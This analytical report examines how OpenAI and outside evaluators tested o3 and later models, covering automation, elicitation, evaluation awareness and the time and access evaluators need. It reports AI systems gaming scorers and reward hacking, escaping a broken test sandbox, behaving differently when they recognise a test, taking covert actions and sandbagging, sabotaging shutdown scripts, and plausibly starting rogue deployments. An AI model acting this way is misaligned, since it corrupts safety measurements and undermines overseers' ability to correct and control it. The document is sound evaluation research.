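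An automated suite with the original scaffold would have ranked o1-preview too low, and running it a hundred times would have made the wrong ranking look more certain. To correct the ranking, someone had to look at why the model was failing and think of a different way to use it.

METR also ran out of time with o1-preview and "could not confidently upper-bound" the models' capabilities. It had received an early version eight days before the later one, which gave it 14 days in all with this family of models, close to the 15 it later had with o3 and o4-mini. A small amount of work on the scaffold had already raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model.

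METR reported a similar problem with o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it had tested the model only with "simple agent scaffolds" and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. METR didn't estimate by how much. o3 was much better than o1-preview at using tools, so a new scaffold might have raised the scores less this time.

OpenAI's own results contain at least one failure of this kind. In one part of the freelance programming test, a model has to choose the best of several proposed solutions. o4-mini did badly because it did not submit its choices in the required format. OpenAI wrote that further elicitation might improve the result, but it published the low score and launched the model without reporting a score with the problem fixed. The task was not especially dangerous, so this probably made no difference to the safety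 decision.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance on the result. If a model fails a simulated attack in all 30 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. If it fails in all 300 trials, the upper limit drops to about 1%. But running more trials doesn't help if a faulty tool makes every trial fail.

A pass-or-fail score can also hide a near miss. On the simpler of OpenAI's two networks, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help but could not carry out the final step, so it failed. OpenAI learned this by tracking intermediate milestones. Even that analysis was rough, because software can easily detect a stolen password in a transcript but less easily detect whether the model gained control of a server.

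Some tests had become too easy to be informative. Both models scored almost perfectly on the coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, and OpenAI described its long biology questions as "reaching saturation". OpenAI can rerun these tests quickly, but it already knows roughly what the results will be. The interview questions also take about an hour, while the research OpenAI wants to learn about takes from a month to more than a year. Experts need a long time to write harder tests, and automating the old ones doesn't speed that up.

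Automated tests can contain errors that persist for months. In July 2025, OpenAI released a corrected version of the freelance programming test, which had given incorrect figures for how much the models would have earned. OpenAI then replaced the test's results in o3's system card, more than three months after the launch.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of claims about AI in published academic papers, likewise argues that a claim about a model's ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the researchers elicited that ability. The argument applies equally to system cards. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same automated cybersecurity test, 5.5% and 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level it did not sell. Customers could not have reached 11.5% with the settings on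 offer, but someone who stole the model's weights might have.

No test result can show that testers have drawn out everything a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper published the same month as o3, points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and treats the right amount of effort as an open question. This partly defends OpenAI, since no amount of time would have given it a true upper limit on what its models could do. OpenAI still had to choose how hard to try, and automation mainly makes it easier to repeat methods that testers have already tried.

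### When the model gets round the test

An automated score is only as reliable as the rule that produces it. o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of METR's 24 runs of one task, and METR had to examine the runs to find out that those scores were false.

OpenAI had earlier given o1-preview a hacking challenge in which it was supposed to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The machine failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the system that managed all the test machines. It tried to repair the broken machine, then started a new copy with a command to print the hidden text, and read the text from the logs.

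A scorer that checks only for the hidden text would record a success, even though the model never attacked the program and so didn't show the skill being tested. That score would also hide the more interesting finding, that the model could get past an obstacle nobody had intended to set. OpenAI noticed the incident and published it, so its automated testing evidently didn't stop its staff from looking at what the model had done. OpenAI also reported that most of the challenges o1-preview and o1-mini solved had shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen.

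OpenAI excluded o3's results with web browsing from several tests because the model could have looked up the answers. On the freelance programming test, staff manually inspected the models' browsing and found no searches for solutions to specific tasks.

That kind of inspection has become more important. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts online but instead recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The final answers were correct, so a program that checked only those would have given full marks.

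People also make mistakes when they check scores. In November 2026, the LessWrong writer peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and the automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating. After skimming those solutions, peralice thought the graders had bugs, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code and the graders were right (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). A rushed human review can therefore be worse than an automatic one. The two work best together when the person has time to investigate disagreements.

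### When the model recognises the test

Models can also behave differently because they realise they are being tested. On one of the same tasks, peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice called the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single artificial task. If the result is representative, an easily recognised test could make Fable 5.2 appear to cheat about a fifth as often as it really does.

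An automated safety test might also make a model look more dangerous than it is because the model has misunderstood what the test is about. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

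Companies don't always measure how large these effects are. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of its automated test transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being tested.

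All of these models are much newer than o3, so the findings can't be applied to its scores. o3 had sandbagged in some of Apollo's staged tests, but there is no comparable measurement of how it reacted to OpenAI's automated ones. The risk also depends on the kind of test. A model that recognises a hacking challenge will probably still try its best unless it has a reason to hide its ability, whereas one that recognises a test of honesty can easily behave better than it otherwise would. Running either kind of test more times won't help if the model recognises it every time.

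### Outside evaluators still had their own work to do

Even perfect automation inside OpenAI would not have given METR or Apollo Research more time. Both groups used their own tasks and scaffolds, which they had to get working with a model they had never used. METR had long automated its own tests, but the slow parts were setting up access, repairing failures and reading suspicious runs.

OpenAI's automation could help outside testers indirectly. OpenAI shared some of its internal results with METR, and faster internal tests might produce such results sooner. But a tester who relies heavily on OpenAI's results doesn't provide a very independent check.

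The framework makes it particularly hard to justify shorter outside testing by pointing to automation. OpenAI lists assessments by independent evaluators among its deep dives, which are meant to validate the automated tests. If the company runs its automated tests faster and more often, it arguably needs these checks more.

In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the purpose as independent evaluation of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Evaluators with good internal access could spend less time rebuilding tools that the company already has. But the pilot appears to be much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety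 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### How much time did automation save?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for how much time automated testing saves. None appears in the published accounts of its reply to the Financial Times, in the framework or in o3's system card. Without one, it's impossible to tell how much of the reduction in testing time came from doing the same work faster and how much from doing less.

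A simple model shows why the figure matters. If people need P days for work that software can't do, and running the tests used to take S days, then automation that makes the running k times faster gives a total of

T = P + S/k

Suppose testing once took 60 days, with 20 days of human work and 40 days of running tests. Making the tests 20 times faster would cut the total to 22 days, and even instant tests would leave the 20 days of human work. To finish in a week, the company would have to hire more people to work in parallel, reuse human work from earlier models, or skip some of it.

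The first two are good ways to save time, and OpenAI certainly reused some work. But the argument is much harder to make given that GPT-4's testing took six months. If that had been one continuous process, automation alone could have cut it to a week only if less than 4% of the time had been human work that software couldn't replace. OpenAI had mostly asked GPT-4's outside testers to explore the model freely, which is among the hardest kinds of testing to automate.

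OpenAI's reply is therefore convincing for the tests OpenAI had already built. Running them automatically throughout training and again on the launch candidates was faster than repeating them by hand, and probably more reliable. It would very likely have caught a large late jump in a skill that the tests measured well. The reply is much weaker for elicitation and for dangers that OpenAI had no test for, and it hardly addresses outside evaluators. A faster test suite at OpenAI would not have given the human testers who complained to the Financial Times the extra days they wanted.

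## Did later work show that the tests had missed anything?

Researchers kept testing o3 after its release, without a launch deadline. If the earlier tests were too short, this later work should reveal problems that those tests missed.

Most later research on o3 gave better measurements of behaviours that testers already knew about. It also revealed shutdown behaviour that nobody had tested for. Nobody appears to have shown that OpenAI rated the model's risk wrongly, which would be by far the most serious finding because the rating determined which safeguards were mandatory.

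### Reward hacking

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, gives far more detail on o3's cheating than OpenAI's summary at launch. METR used RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and HCAST, a broader suite of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores and, if they found cheating, every other run of that task. HCAST scores are capped, so cheating doesn't stand out, and METR instead had another AI model flag suspicious runs for people to review.

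| Tasks | Runs in which o3 reward-hacked |
|---|---|
| All of METR's tasks, as OpenAI reported at launch | about 1% |
| HCAST | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench | more than 30% |
| Optimize a Kernel, part of RE-Bench | 21% (successful attempts only) |
| The RE-Bench task with the most cheating | 100% |

The RE-Bench figure follows from METR's statement that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common there as on HCAST. It is consistent with the 1% reported at launch if only about one run in a hundred came from RE-Bench. The overall rate therefore depended heavily on the mix of tasks and did not show that o3 cheated routinely on some of them. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though harder tasks or a different scaffold may also have contributed.

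These rates may be too low. METR compared its two detection methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. The AI monitor caught four cases and the search for high scores caught three, with two cases caught by both. If the methods miss cases independently, the likely total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so the monitor caught about two thirds of them. The sample is very small, but at the same detection rate, o3's true rate on HCAST would be about 1% rather than 0.7%.

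METR published all this about seven weeks after launch, but the rates come from tests it ran before launch on an earlier version of o3, so its testers found the problem in the time they had. METR saw similar results with the released model, which is some evidence that the late changes to o3 made little difference to this behaviour.

METR also tested whether o3 understood that it was cheating. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added an instruction either to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 attempts with each instruction. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences.

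A software engineer got the same basic result in a small independent replication. He or she asked o3 to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and it cheated in all 10 runs, according to an AI judge. Telling it not to copy the finished model didn't help. Adding that cheating would mean disqualification reduced the count to 3 in 10, but cheating rose again when the engineer rewrote the task as an ordinary request from a colleague. Ten runs per prompt are too few for precise rates, and the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples.

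METR's experiments with extra instructions needed only 20 attempts per prompt, so METR could well have run them before launch if it had had a few more days. But the results would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for reward hacking, and METR considered the cheating it had seen relatively benign because it was so easy to spot. METR was more worried that training a model not to cheat might teach it to cheat less visibly.

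Better access also helped. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier to look for reward hacking in o3's chain of thought. OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 past queries and gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. The flagged reasoning discussed cheating in terse but readable language. OpenAI could have offered this kind of check before launch without sharing every chain of thought.

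### Covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a much broader study of deception than the one Apollo had done for the launch. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7% of the time.

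The researchers then trained experimental versions of both models to reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini. On a separate set of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. That set included prompts that might lead a model to deceive, such as a request to improve code, so the 31.4% isn't an estimate for all ChatGPT conversations.

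Part of the improvement may have come from o3 recognizing that it was being tested. The share of cases in which it mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% before the training to 4.5% after. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they inserted them. In similar situations outside a test, o3 might therefore have acted covertly more often than the original 13%. The scenarios also relied heavily on pressure and conflicting goals, so success in them might not carry over to a model that had developed a hidden goal of its own.

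Apollo had already reported before launch that o3 deceived and sandbagged, so the study mainly measured a known problem better. Extra days in April would have added little, because Apollo needed time to build new environments and the study relied on rate-limited access to the models' internal reasoning, which Apollo does not appear to have had for the launch assessment. A rate of 13% would not have put o3 at High, because the April 2025 framework lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards only as research categories.

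In April 2026, OpenAI added tests to the system card of how easily a monitor could catch such behaviour by reading o3's chain of thought. The suite had 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Its score combines the share of bad cases that the monitor catches with the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI reported that o3's reasoning was at least as easy to monitor as o1's wherever it had data for both models.

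This was new and fairly reassuring information about o3, and it would have been a reason to rely more on monitoring rather than to delay the launch. Extending the testing in April 2025 could not have produced it with these methods, because OpenAI took them from papers published in December 2025 and in 2026.

### Made-up claims

Soon after launch, users began complaining that o3 made things up. thezvi collected some of their posts in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. After using the model for a few days, Peter Wildeford thought it was smarter than any other he had tried, but complained that it tried to "sneak fabricated info into my email drafts".

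Such posts can't show how often this happened, because people are more likely to write about a bad experience. But OpenAI had measured a closely related problem before launch. On a set of questions about people, o3 invented answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1. It also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with o1's 47%. OpenAI noted that o3 tended to make more claims overall, and that finding out why would take more research.

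That test covers false facts about the world, but it doesn't measure how often o3 falsely claimed to have done something, such as running a program or checking a file. The system card includes Apollo's examples of o3 lying about its actions, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary use. Users noticed the fabrication within days, so testers probably could have noticed it too, even in a short window, if someone's job had been to use the model for everyday work and check its claims.

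### Shutdown

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, announced on 24 May 2025 that o3 sometimes prevented its own shutdown. In Palisade's test, models requested simple maths problems one at a time. A message then warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. o4-mini did so once. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* adds that the Claude, Gemini and Grok models always complied when given this instruction.

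With 100 runs, o3's true rate in this setup could plausibly be between about 3% and 14%. The bigger dispute is over what the behaviour means.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the models were confused about which of two instructions took priority, finishing the maths problems or accepting a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When DeepMind's researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs. They also complied when warned that the model would be wiped and replaced, which should have provoked any instinct to survive.

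Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions did not completely stop the resistance. DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. DeepMind concluded that the behaviour was too sensitive to wording to be good evidence of a survival drive, but still saw a real risk of accidents.

A commenter on the post objected that a model can be dangerous without a survival drive if it works out that a shutdown would stop it from completing its task, which is true of almost any task. I find this a persuasive reason to care about the result, but DeepMind's experiments are still a good reason not to describe o3 as wanting to stay alive.

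OpenAI's system card doesn't report a shutdown test by anyone, which makes this the clearest case of a behaviour that the launch tests left out. Lack of time is a poor explanation, because Palisade's test is simple enough that a tester who had thought of it could probably have built and run it within a week. A result of 7 in 100 would not have met any High threshold, but OpenAI could have used it to improve o3's training or to warn developers who planned to let the model run unattended.

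### Was the biology rating wrong?

OpenAI was most likely to have misrated its models in biology, where it already thought they were close to High. In the week after launch, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published results from their Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in practical lab work. The two groups developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields.

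OpenAI had tested the same kind of skill before launch, using 350 questions from SecureBio. But each question in its version had a single correct choice, and even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. The published test requires the model to identify every correct statement, which makes guessing much harder. o3's clear lead over specialists on that test was therefore a better measurement of something OpenAI already broadly knew. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, similarly found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions.

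This probably didn't require more testing time either. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that the researchers had sent their results to the major AI companies months before. Those results may not have included o3, however. OpenAI told the magazine that it had added new protections against biological risks to the models it had just released.

The High threshold is about helping beginners, and a model that can answer virologists' questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a virus. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* acknowledges that how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk is an open question. Researchers tried to answer it with two experiments, and got very different results.

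In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some could use o3 and other leading models, while the rest had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone, so the beginners were not using them to their full ability.

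*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 beginners worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, which together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading AI models, including o3, o4-mini and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

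The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. The AI group did better at cell culture, 69% to 55%, and got further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against treating this as a worst case, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and a determined attacker might use the models much better.

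I think the laboratory trial is closer to what OpenAI's threshold describes, because someone making a weapon has to do the work by hand. Its result is consistent with a rating just below High, but also with a model that gave real help to a few skilled or persistent beginners. Participants in both experiments could use several companies' models, so neither experiment shows the effect of o3 alone.

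OpenAI has continued to defend the rating. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and BGR quotes the company as still placing o3 below that level. In June 2025, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Axios (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*) that he expected some of o3's successors to reach High. These statements are consistent with the launch decision, but they come from the company that made it.

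Critics have mostly attacked the evidence for such ratings. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argued that multiple-choice tests of the earlier o1-preview did not support the company's conclusion about beginners. It also noted that OpenAI released o1-preview before it had finished developing a hands-on laboratory test. A few weeks after o3's launch, Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 and applied stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI could have done the same with o3 without first proving that the model had reached High.

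Time was an obstacle here, unlike with the shutdown test. An eight-week trial can't fit into the 15 days METR had, and recruiting people and equipping a laboratory take more time. OpenAI could have run such a trial on an earlier model or on a version of o3 from the winter, then used automated tests to check how much the final model had changed.

A High rating would not necessarily have stopped the launch, but OpenAI would have had to show that its protections were good enough, which might have been difficult. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants had little trouble getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. That figure covers several companies' models, though, and the experiment did not test o3's biological monitor separately.

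### Why the absence of a disaster proves little

Nobody has publicly linked o3 to a catastrophe of the kind OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. This is only weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because a catastrophe was unlikely within a year or two even if the tests had missed something important.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability. Suppose also that such a miss would lead to a disaster within a year 1% of the time, and that there would be no disaster otherwise. After a quiet year, the probability of a miss should be

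0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%

The year without a disaster has barely changed the estimate. The same person would still have been right to worry before launch, since a 0.5% chance of disaster is very serious when thousands of people could die.

There are other possible reasons why no attack has been reported. Few people want to make a biological weapon, and those who do still need materials and laboratory skills. OpenAI's refusals and monitoring may have stopped some of them. An attacker might also need years to finish, or might have switched to a stronger model.

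A lack of reports is much better evidence about common behaviour than about rare and dangerous abilities. If o3 had insulted one user in every hundred, the public would have known within hours. The public can't easily check for a rare and dangerous ability by using the released model, because it refuses many of the relevant requests. Few researchers outside OpenAI could test a version without those refusals, and fewer still could fine-tune one, so the lack of a published challenge to o3's rating is also only weak evidence that the rating was right.

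## How much time and access would be enough?

No amount of time would have guaranteed that testers found everything o3 could do. But Europe now has an official estimate that a proper evaluation usually takes at least 20 business days, or four working weeks. METR had 15 days for o3 and o4-mini together, and some testers reportedly had less than a week.

The figure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, OpenAI has signed the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. That was nearly three months after o3's launch, so OpenAI could not have broken the Code when it tested o3, but the Code is still a useful measure of how rushed that testing was.

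### What the Code asks for

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. As an example, the Code describes a period of at least 20 days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control.

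A company could therefore defend allowing fewer than 20 days for a routine test of a familiar kind of model, and an evaluator with a new method could ask for more. The rule covers both the company's own testers and outside ones.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight AI companies' external testing with the Code. According to its summary, a company can do without outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search. In the second case, the company must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

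To use the first exception, a company compares its new model with a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the Code came out can qualify, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so OpenAI could use o3 as a reference without showing that o3's own evaluators had enough time. But the new model must score no higher than o3 on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The exception would therefore mostly cover smaller or cheaper models, not the company's next flagship.

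### How far short was METR's time with o3?

The answer depends on which kind of days OpenAI was counting. The table is based on the assumption that METR started as late as it could have and finished on launch day.

| Meaning of "15 days" | Working days | Share of 20 | Launch date if METR had had 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 working days | 15 | 75% | 23 April |
| 15 calendar days | 11 | 55% | 29 April |

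OpenAI could have met the norm by giving METR the models one or two weeks earlier, or by delaying the launch by the same amount. The Code doesn't specify whether testing two models together requires more time than testing one. If so, METR's shortfall was larger than one or two weeks.

Nine more working days could have mattered, because METR had tested o3 only with simple scaffolds, and two weeks of elicitation by UK AISI had clearly improved another model's results. Testers who had less than a week got at most about a quarter of the usual testing time.

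### What the law requires

The AI Act itself doesn't specify how many days testing should take. It requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what this means in practice. The Code gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but EU regulators will assume that a company that follows it is complying with the Act. A company that hasn't signed has to prove compliance another way, and could try to do so with shorter tests.

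These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, which include o3. Even then, it seems unlikely that anyone could penalise OpenAI for the length of tests it ran before the obligations began.

American law is weaker on this point. No federal law set a minimum testing period when OpenAI released o3. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. It doesn't set a minimum period either, so a company could comply by truthfully reporting that an evaluator had three days.

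The industry's position leaves companies a lot of discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement their internal assessments.

### Time is only one part of access

An evaluator with 20 days and no access to a model's reasoning may learn less than one with 10 days and full access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three things a company can give an evaluator (access to the model, information about it, and time) and combines them into three access levels.

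| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | queries to the model, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chains of thought; safety filters on or off | also fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | also the model's internal activity, and full control over fine-tuning |
| Information | topics in the training data; system prompt; statements about internal test results; details of safeguards | also settings for tools, and the methods of internal tests | also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports |
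| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | minor updates or low-risk models | significant jumps in capability | step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

METR's arrangement for o3 probably fell short of Level 1. METR had too little time and, judging by OpenAI's summary of its work, no access to the full chain of thought. Level 1 requires only statements about internal test results, and OpenAI gave METR some of the actual results, so METR's access may have exceeded Level 1 in that respect. OpenAI has not said publicly whether METR could use a helpful-only version, switch off safety filters or learn what was in the training data.

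METR may have had more access than the records show. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, treats "not documented" as unreported rather than absent, and the same reading should apply here. But o3 was a significant jump in capability, for which Charnock and colleagues would recommend Level 2 access. They think companies could already provide that level without significant security risks.

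Their levels are less helpful on time, because Levels 1 and 2 have the same 20-day minimum. Yet they describe Level 1 as too short for evaluators to repeat tests or design their own, and Level 2 as long enough to do both. They also write in places that the Code requires 20 days, although its drafters gave that figure as an example. As of January 2026, they knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

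In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a voluntary standard written by evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. Under the standard, evaluators often need 20 business days or more for substantially new systems. It recommends giving them the system prompt, information about training, existing internal results and known weaknesses, where these matter for the test. It also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if customers can.

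METR reported that its staff contributed to AEF-1. The standard could therefore draw on their practical experience, but people who want longer and deeper access also helped decide how much evaluators need. The EU's figure carries somewhat more weight because its drafters were not writing on behalf of evaluators.

### What longer testing costs

Giving outside evaluators more time delays the release, and a two-week wait can matter a lot to a company whose competitors release models every few weeks. Staff also have to supervise the evaluators, answer their questions and keep the test version running. It would help to appoint one person to coordinate this work, as companies in other industries do for outside assessments.

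Evaluators also have limited staff. Spending 20 business days on each of OpenAI's four launches between February and April 2025, one after another, would have taken 16 weeks, so an evaluator would have had to test several models at once or skip some.

A longer testing period also gives the company more time to change the model while evaluators are still working on an older checkpoint. Freezing the model would solve this problem but lengthen the delay.

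Deeper access adds security risks. Someone who can see the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out details of its design, and someone with a helpful-only version could misuse it. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Companies can reduce these risks by giving evaluators temporary accounts or having them work on company premises.

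Better access can sometimes save time. Suppose a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. A tester who asks the question 100 times will usually see that answer between zero and five times, so her estimate of the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. If she can see the model's output probabilities, she may be able to read off the 2% from a single query. This works much less well for a model like o3, whose answer depends on a long chain of thought that can differ each time. Charnock and colleagues conclude that richer access can only partly make up for a short testing period, because evaluators need time to use the access.

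### Why more access did not settle GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much access can add. METR had about three weeks, the same time it said it had for o3, but OpenAI also let it see the model's reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist". METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

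A checklist can answer questions that no number of test runs would. For example, an evaluator reading a model's chain of thought needs to know whether the company trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. If the company did, harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. The company can say in one sentence whether it did this, but the evaluator has to trust the answer unless she can inspect the training records.

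For GPT-5, OpenAI also invited a panel of outside specialists to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice. This is closer to the open-ended expert search missing from OpenAI's account of o3's testing.

By June 2026, METR had even better access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Yet METR could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

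METR tried three ways of handling these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives 50%, but from only six tasks. Even after reading all of the model's reasoning, the evaluator may still not know whether the model could have done those four tasks honestly.

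More time might have helped METR close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. But METR also had too few suitable tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates take people eight hours or less, and it considered an estimate of 270 hours far outside the range its tests could measure reliably. Evaluators need harder tasks ready before a company hands over a model.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI progress. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice more serious misalignment. METR might worry more about a better-behaved model, because that model could have learned to hide what it was doing.

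### Testing the company instead of the model

METR now doubts that the weeks before a launch are the best time to look for misaligned models. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), it argued that a company may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, so a test just before launch can come too late. METR wanted companies to disclose how they handle such risks, even for unreleased models, and to protect whistleblowers better.

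In November 2025, METR announced that it would assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry. It published the first, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, after testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR private information, including how they used the models.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR wrote that its access let it reach this conclusion without the caveats of its earlier work, and that periodic assessments looked "much more promising" for evaluating misalignment than assessing one model at its launch.

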